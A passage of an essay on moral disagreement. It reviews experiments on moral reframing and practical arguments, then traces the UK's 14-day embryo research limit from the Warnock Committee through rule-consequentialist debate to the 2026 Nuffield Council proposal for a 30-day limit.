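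In the Lords it was especially hard to tell a sincere concern from a tactic. A peer who thinks assisted dying is wrong may propose an amendment because it would protect patients if the bill passed, or because debating it takes up time. Hundreds of amendments can together prevent a vote, even if each one looks reasonable.

### Experiments on borrowed values

Psychologists have tested whether people can persuade opponents by appealing to the opponents' own moral values, a technique called moral reframing. In an early experiment, published in 2013, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave about 300 Americans messages in favour of protecting the environment. Messages about pollution and physical purity, which conservatives tend to care about more than liberals do, largely removed the gap between the two groups' environmental attitudes.

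In a 2015 paper, Feinberg and Willer showed that people rarely do this unprompted. They asked liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives, and conservatives to write an argument for making English the official language that would persuade liberals. Only 9 per cent of the liberals and 8 per cent of the conservatives appealed to the other side's values. In further experiments, conservatives viewed same-sex marriage more favourably after reading that gay couples were proud and patriotic Americans, and liberals viewed military spending more favourably after reading that the armed forces help poor people and minorities to advance. Fenton-Glynn used the same technique in his speech, appealing to Labour's concern for the poor to argue against a bill that most voting Labour MPs supported.

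The early samples were small. Dividing 200 people by message and political side leaves about 50 in each group. Two groups of that size have to differ by around 0.4 standard deviations to reach statistical significance, so these results may be exaggerated, like those of the small Iranian survey.

Larger tests suggest that reframing has a modest effect. Jan Voelkel, Joseph Mernyk and Willer reported in 2023 on two experiments with 4,138 Americans, one with a nationally representative sample. A presidential candidate who defended progressive economic policies by appealing to patriotism, family and tradition won more support than one who appealed to equality and social justice, with the gain coming from conservatives and moderates. A 2024 study of 59,440 people in 63 countries compared eleven ways of encouraging action on climate change, one of which appealed to loyalty, authority and purity.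 None of the eleven raised belief in climate change or support for climate policies by as much as 3 points on a 100-point scale, and the moral appeal was not the best on either measure. But the study averaged over people of all political views, and reframing is meant for those who start on the other side.

These experiments don't test how people respond when they doubt the speaker. In most of them, people read a text by a stranger, whereas MPs usually know which colleagues have opposed assisted dying all their lives.

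Arguments about safeguards differ from moral reframing because they replace a moral reason with a practical one. Andrew Luttrell, Aviva Philipp-Muller and Richard Petty found in 2019 that moral arguments against a person's view were more persuasive than practical ones if the view rested on moral concerns, and that practical arguments were more persuasive if it did not. That finding suggests an argument about panels and prognoses would work well on someone like Lamb and poorly on a supporter who regards the right to decide as a matter of justice.

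Practical arguments may also change how far people see an issue as a moral one. Rabia Kodapanakkal and colleagues (2022) ran three experiments with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 American adults. Some participants read moral arguments against crime-surveillance technology or hiring algorithms, some read arguments against them on practical grounds such as cost, and a control group read neither. The largest experiment had roughly 700 people for each kind of message, enough to detect differences of about 0.1 standard deviations, whereas the small studies could detect only differences about four times as large. Both kinds of argument turned people against the technologies. The moral arguments also made people see the issue as more of a moral matter and less open to compromise, while the practical ones made them see it as less of a moral matter.

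Few people have strong views about hiring algorithms, and attitudes to assisted dying are probably much harder to shift. But if the result carries over, it should worry campaigners who think that helping someone to die is always wrong. They may win a vote by criticising a bill's safeguards, but leave their audience more willing to accept the next bill if its safeguards are better.

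## The 14-day limit on embryo research: agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reasons

Parliament could not agree on a law about assisted dying, but its limit on embryo research has lasted since 1990. The law lets scientists keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for up to 14 days after fertilisation. Its supporters accepted this limit for conflicting reasons, and some people never accepted it.

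### The committee's problem

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in July 1978. IVF produced some embryos that no woman would carry, and researchers wanted to study them. In 1982 the British government appointed the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee of 16 people, including doctors, lawyers, social workers and a theologian. The committee took evidence from organisations as different as the Medical Research Council and the Salvation Army, and the public sent 695 letters and submissions.

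The Warnock Committee's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) describes two groups who could hardly engage with each other's arguments. Opponents of research held that an embryo has the same status as a child because of its potential, and that nobody may experiment on a human being who cannot consent. They admitted that a ban would slow work on infertility and inherited disease and stop some of it, but thought the principle outweighed any benefit of the research. Some supporters saw the embryo as only a collection of cells. Most thought it deserved more respect than a laboratory animal, but that the benefits of research could outweigh this respect.

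The committee did not think that adding up benefits and harms could settle the matter, because a procedure might be unacceptable whatever its benefits. It also could not appeal to shared feelings, as it did over commercial surrogacy agencies, which nearly everyone wanted to ban. It found that people agreed only in wanting "some barriers that are not to be crossed", and disagreed about where those barriers should go.

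*Moral Thinking and Government Policy* (Warnock 1985), written by the committee's chairman, describes how the committee looked for a question it could answer. Some members began by asking when life begins, but eggs and sperm are also alive, and that does not settle how to treat them. Asking whether an embryo has rights did not help either, because the law gave it none, and asking about its moral rights is the same as asking how people ought to treat it. Warnock thought the same of asking whether an embryo is a person. The committee therefore asked directly how it is right to treat an embryo.

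According to Hansard's *Human Fertilisation*, the Marquess of Reading complained in the House of Lords that the report denied embryos the status of persons without defining a person. His complaint has some force, because Warnock wrote that the majority were saying an embryo "did not count" before day 14, which comes close to answering the question they had put aside.

### Why fourteen days

Even among people who accepted research, the committee received several proposals for a limit.

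| Proposed limit, in days after fertilisation | Who proposed it | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Some groups that gave evidence | The embryo begins to implant in the womb |
| 11 to 13 | Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians | Implantation ends |
| 14 | British Medical Association | The primitive streak is about to appear |
| 17 | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists | Early neural development begins |
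| A few days before 22 or 23 | Some who thought only pain mattered | The neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, begins to close |

The primitive streak is a heap of cells that appears at one end of the embryo on about day 15. Two streaks sometimes form, and this is the last stage at which identical twins can arise. The committee treated the streak as the start of the embryo's development as an individual and chose a limit just before it. People who preferred to stop at the end of implantation could accept this limit, because implantation ends at about the same time.

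Biology did not require a limit at 14 days. The report says that development is continuous, with no single stage after which an embryo should not be kept alive, but that the committee needed a precise limit "in order to allay public anxiety". Someone who thinks an embryo is a person from fertilisation can also reply that twinning shows only that one individual sometimes becomes two. The primitive streak is most persuasive to people who already doubt that an embryo is an individual and want to know when the doubt ends.

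Warnock accepted the benefits of research partly on utilitarian grounds, but admitted that the choice of day 14 was intuitive and perhaps sentimental. She rejected a limit based only on pain, because it would let a scientist keep embryos alive for weeks under anaesthetic. A utilitarian could answer that the public's horror at this is a harm, but the limit would then be there to protect the public, not the embryo.

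Warnock also wanted a number that an inspector could check. "Everybody can count up to 14," she says in BioNews' *Baroness Mary Warnock interview on the 14 day rule*, and she thought Parliament would not have passed a limit defined only by a stage of development. BioNews' *The Warnock Report and the 14 day rule* reports her insisting that the number was not wholly arbitrary, since before the primitive streak appears there is no spinal cord or nervous system and so no risk of suffering. An embryo at day 13 differs little from one at day 15, but a law needs a date, and like the defenders of Walzer's threshold, she could say that a vague boundary need not be arbitrary.

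### Seven dissenters

Seven of the 16 members signed dissents about research. Madeline Carriline, John Marshall and Jean Walker wanted to ban all of it. They agreed with Warnock that no scientific fact settles when a person comes into existence. But they argued that an embryo deserves protection even before it is a person, because it will become one in the right surroundings. They concluded that it was wrong "to create something with the potential for becoming a human person" and then destroy it.

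Warnock replied that an egg is also a potential person under certain conditions, and that nobody mourns lost eggs. The dissenters had already argued that an egg alone will not become a person even in the best conditions, whereas an embryo will if somebody transfers it to a womb. But an embryo in a dish also needs somebody's help, and the two sides disagreed about whether anyone owes it that.

The same three members also argued from consequences. They thought IVF doctors could improve their technique as heart surgeons had, by trying to save every patient and without killing any to gain knowledge. They predicted that doctors would harvest more eggs than they needed to have embryos left over, and that "limitations on the time and type of research would be eroded". Like the archbishop who called the assisted dying bill wrong in principle and also flawed, they said openly that the procedure was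 wrong whatever its consequences, and they offered their prediction as a separate argument to people who did not share that view.

Four others, Scott Baker, A. O. Dyson, N. Edwards and Wendy Greengross, accepted research on "spare" embryos left over from IVF but not the creation of embryos for research. They argued partly from the doctrine of double effect. A doctor who creates several embryos to give a couple a child does not aim to produce spares. This may excuse creating the spares, but it does not excuse experimenting on them, since the researcher chooses to experiment and needs the embryo to do so. The distinction between spare embryos and those created for research would need another basis, such as a spare embryo's lack of any future whether or not anyone studies it.

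Thirteen members of the Warnock committee supported some research, but only nine supported creating embryos for it. Warnock acknowledged that no compromise was available between allowing research and banning it. The 14-day limit was a compromise among people who thought some research was permissible.

### From report to law

The report nearly failed in February 1985, when the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill by the MP Enoch Powell that would have ended embryo research. Opponents stopped the bill from becoming law by using up the time available for it. Warnock attacked the bill in *The Times*, and Johnson (1985) wrote in *Embryonic Debate Aborted* that her article had shown him that the report was "an unblushing plea for moral relativism".

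Warnock said that there are no moral experts whose verdict others must accept, rejecting a proposal by the philosophers Peter Singer and Deane Wells to fill committees like hers with people trained in ethics. This did not make her a relativist, someone who thinks that moral views are true only relative to a person or a society, because she argued for her own view and against others. Her claim was about law, which has to bind everybody, including people who think it mistaken. She hoped for a rule to which everyone would consent "whatever their mental reservations".

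By April 1990 opinion in the Commons had reversed, and MPs voted by 364 to 193 to allow research. Warnock thought the six years between the report and the law had given the public time to get used to the idea. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act forbids keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears or after 14 days, whichever comes first. It also set up a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which must license each project.

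### A constraint and a useful rule

Two scientists who both destroy their embryos on day 14 would look the same to an inspector, even if they had different reasons for stopping. One might believe that once the primitive streak appears, there is an individual whom nobody may use for research, so she sees the limit as the start of a constraint. The other might think that embryos of that age have no interests, but that research will survive only if the public trusts scientists to stop somewhere. He supports the limit because it does good when everybody keeps it.

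Philosophers call a general version of the second position rule consequentialism. Rule consequentialists judge an act by whether it breaks a rule, and judge the rules by how well things would go if people generally accepted them. Brad Hooker, who gave the view's best-known modern defence in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), counts the difficulty of teaching the rules as well as the benefits of having them, so a few simple rules usually work better than a long list of exceptions.

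An invented example shows when a flat rule does better than case-by-case judgement. Suppose scientists propose a hundred projects that would go past day 14. Ten would each do 8 units of good, and ninety would each do 4 units of harm, mainly by discrediting research that the public had agreed to tolerate. A panel that judges 80 per cent of each kind correctly will approve eight good projects and eighteen bad ones, for a net result of 64 − 72 = −8. A ban produces zero, which is slightly better. If the panel is right 90 per cent of the time, it will approve nine of each, for a net result of 72 − 36 = +36, and the ban is much worse. The two policies do equally well when the panel is right about 82 per cent of the time.

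Suppose a scientist on one of the ten good projects knows that two more days with an embryo would reveal the cause of many miscarriages without causing harm. The standard objection to rule consequentialism is that if he cares about the rule only because it does good, it seems absurd to keep it when breaking it does more good. J. J. C. Smart called keeping the rule in such cases "rule worship". If the rule consequentialist responds by adding an exception, the same argument will lead to another, and then another. David Lyons argued in 1965 that some forms of the theory would recommend the same acts as ordinary consequentialism.

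Hooker answers that people could not learn or trust a rule with unlimited exceptions, so the best rules would not have unlimited exceptions. He also denies that his theory starts from a duty to do as much good as possible. He accepts the theory because it fits and explains the moral judgements people hold with most confidence, including their judgement about the surgeon. This removes the inconsistency, but a consequentialist who does start from that duty has no reason to follow him.

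R. M. Hare, an Oxford utilitarian, accepted the duty to do the most good but divided moral thinking into two levels in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles and feel guilty if they break them. At the critical level, they choose those principles by their consequences and decide what to do when the principles conflict. An "archangel" with perfect knowledge and no self-interest would need only critical thinking. Human beings lack time and information and easily persuade themselves that their own case is special, so Hare thought they should normally keep to their principles.

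On Hare's view, the scientist with the promising embryo should distrust his own certainty. He stands to gain from the discovery, and the laboratory on day 14 is a bad place for critical thinking. Parliament can do that thinking when it reviews the limit. This is a good answer to most scientists who believe they have found an exception, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, which supposes that the scientist is right. Hare shows only that he is probably wrong. Bernard Williams also doubted that one person could feel horror at breaking a rule while regarding that horror as only a useful habit. If the scientist thinks of his horror at day 15 this way, it may not stop him when he most wants to go on.

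### Agreement without a shared theory

The 14-day limit is an example of what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in a 1995 article and in *Legal Reasoning and Political Conflict* (1996), called an incompletely theorized agreement. People may agree that the law should protect endangered species, for example, without agreeing on why. Some believe that human beings owe something to other species, and others hope to find new medicines.

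Sunstein thought that judges and citizens need such agreements because they have to live together and have little time. When a decision is narrow, the state does not declare the loser's deepest beliefs false, and she may win the next one. Rawls asked citizens to find reasons that others could accept, whereas Sunstein required only that they agree on the result. But a result without an agreed reason gives no guidance when circumstances change. If the limit is justified by the appearance of the primitive streak at about 14 days, it should stay there, but if it is justified by public trust, it can move once the public trusts a different number.

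Derek Parfit hoped that the theories themselves would agree. In *On What Matters* (2011), he restated Kant's ethics as the claim that everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally choose. He argued that only the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them meet this test. In his view, we each have strong impartial reasons to choose those principles, and even people who would lose by them have no personal reasons strong enough to make that choice irrational. If so, Kantians should accept the principles that rule consequentialists recommend. Parfit thought the same principles also follow from a third theory, which holds that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. He compared the three theories to people climbing one mountain from different sides.

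Susan Wolf objected, in a commentary printed with the book, that the merger loses something Kantians care about. A person who greatly values control over her own life could rationally prefer a principle that stops others from using her without her consent, even if a more permissive principle would save more lives. If that preference is rational, it is not clear that Kantians have to accept the principle with the best results. Parfit's Kantian has in effect agreed to choose rules by their outcomes, which is a large part of what deontologists dispute.

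Parfit's test is also hard to apply to embryos, because it depends on what everyone could rationally choose and embryos cannot choose. Newborn babies cannot choose either, yet Kantians would not leave them out. Anyone applying the test therefore has to decide first whether an embryo's interests limit the choice, and the Warnock committee could not agree about that.

### When scientists reached the limit

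For 26 years the limit barely restricted scientists, because no one could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for much more than a week. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York kept embryos developing for 12 or 13 days, then ended the experiments to comply with the rule. Warnock said that year that it was too soon to extend a limit researchers had only just reached, and advised them to spend some time studying the second week.

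In *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* (2022), the American law professor Henry Greely observed that nobody had found a generally satisfactory new limit, and he proposed setting one according to what researchers need. Embryos from miscarriages and abortions are very hard to obtain for the first four or five weeks after fertilisation, so that is when scientists most need embryos grown in the laboratory. His proposal replaces the committee's method, since it gives opponents of research no reason that concerns the embryo.

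The HFEA joined the calls for change, backing an extension to 28 days in late 2024. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an independent body that advises on ethics in medicine and biology, then carried out what it calls the most extensive review since the limit became law. On 8 December 2026 it announced that there was a strong case for a maximum of 30 days. It expects research between days 14 and 30 to improve the success of IVF, reduce miscarriages and explain some developmental conditions. A 30-day limit would let scientists watch the neural tube close and the first organs form.

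Under the council's proposal, a scientist who wanted to go past day 14 would have to justify a particular time limit for the project, up to a maximum of 30 days, and the HFEA would make that limit an enforceable condition of the licence. This combines the flat rule with the panel in the example above. The panel decides about each project, and the 30-day ceiling limits the damage if the panel decides badly.

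More than 200 people took part in the public dialogue that the council commissioned with the Sciencewise programme, according to Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025). Of these, 129 joined discussions in 21 community groups. About 100 others, chosen to broadly reflect the population, met six times in February and March 2026 and heard from specialists in science, law, ethics and faith. They considered whether to keep the limit, move it, or replace it with case-by-case decisions.

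By the end they agreed on five principles, including that research should have a clear scientific purpose or public benefit and that regulation should be strong and open. Most wanted a fixed legal limit, but they disagreed about where to set it. They also said that research must never continue once an embryo could feel pain. Scientists generally think embryos can't feel pain until many weeks after day 30, so this principle would not rule out the council's proposal, but it would not have ruled out a limit of day 60 either.

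Nobody asked the participants to vote on the options, so the dialogue supports the safeguards much better than it supports a 30-day limit. Norah Fogarty, a researcher at King's College London, praised the council for bringing the public back into the conversation, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*. She said that changing the rule was an ethical question for society, not a scientific one. Robin Lovell-Badge of the Francis Crick Institute welcomed the extension on condition that review and oversight were robust.

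### Was it ever a moral constraint?

Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, was much less impressed. She pointed out that the limit forbade something nobody could do, and that scientists began asking for an extension when they became able to do it. She suggested that the limit had perhaps never been a moral constraint but only "a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept".

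The committee's words about allaying public anxiety support her. But a rule can be a constraint even for someone who never has the chance to break it, as the rule against killing patients for their organs is for most surgeons. The laboratories that stopped at day 13 in 2016 were also giving up something they wanted. A better test of whether a rule was a constraint for someone is what would make that person give it up. People who accepted day 14 because the primitive streak marks the beginning of an individual have learned nothing since 1984 that should change their minds, because better culture methods do not alter what the streak is. If the promise of better IVF does change their minds, the limit was at most a threshold for them.

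Smajdor also objected that the public heard about the benefits of the extension from scientists, who have the most to gain from it. She recalled that scientists had once said embryonic stem cells would cure all kinds of diseases. Consequentialists should take this objection more seriously than anyone, since their case depends on the estimate of the benefits. The council could meet part of the objection by having the HFEA publish, some years after the change, what each project past day 14 had discovered.

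Opponents of all embryo research had no reason to wait for such results. LifeNews' *UK Scientists Want to Kill Unborn Babies With Beating Hearts* (2026) reports that Right To Life UK called the plan "extreme and inhumane" and asked the government to reject it. LifeNews' *British Scientists Want to Create More Human-Animal Embryos for Experimentation* (2026), which carries the response of the Society for the Protection of Unborn Children, emphasises that the new limit would also cover embryos mixed with animal genetic material. A human heart begins to beat about three weeks after fertilisation. Someone who believes an embryo has a right to life from the start would object just as firmly to research on day 5, so the mention of beating hearts in the first headline is probably aimed at readers who accepted day 14 but are unsure about day 30.

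These opponents can say that the three dissenters were right about erosion. Supporters can answer that the limit has lasted 36 years, longer than a slippery slope would suggest, and that the council is openly asking Parliament to change the law. But the reason for the limit has changed. The committee in 1984 chose a day just before an event it thought morally important, whereas the council in 2026 chose a day late enough for scientists to study events that interest them, including the closing of the neural tube, which some utilitarians in 1984 had wanted the limit to exclude.

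The table shows how far each reason for accepting day 14 extends to day 30.

| Reason for accepting day 14 | Does it support day 30? |
|---|---|
| An embryo that cannot feel pain has no interests to weigh | Yes, if it still cannot feel pain |
| An individual exists only after the primitive streak forms | No |
| An embryo deserves more protection as it develops | Only if the benefits are larger than those that justified day 14 |
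| A clear limit keeps the public's trust | Yes, if people trust the new limit and do not expect it to move again soon |
| All research is wrong, but a limit is better than none | No, because day 30 allows more of it |

The compromise worked well for patients and researchers, giving them a stable law under which IVF improved and scientists learned to grow embryos up to the limit. It also gave people who wanted some limit one that held. Those who accepted it because of the primitive streak now have grounds for feeling that other supporters have left the agreement, although those supporters never promised to share their reason.

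People who believed that embryo research was wrong in itself got the least from the 14-day limit. *A briefing on the HFEA consultation* notes that the embryo's "special status" is still the stated basis of the legislation, which acknowledges their concern. But in 1995 the American bioethicist Daniel Callahan wrote that respecting embryos while destroying them was "an odd form of esteem". Opponents of the research had lost the vote in 1990, and the limit permitted less of what they thought was wrong. They did not consent to it in the sense that Warnock hoped for, but most of them obeyed the law and went on arguing. Without shared reasons, that may be the most a rule can achieve among people who think it permits killing.
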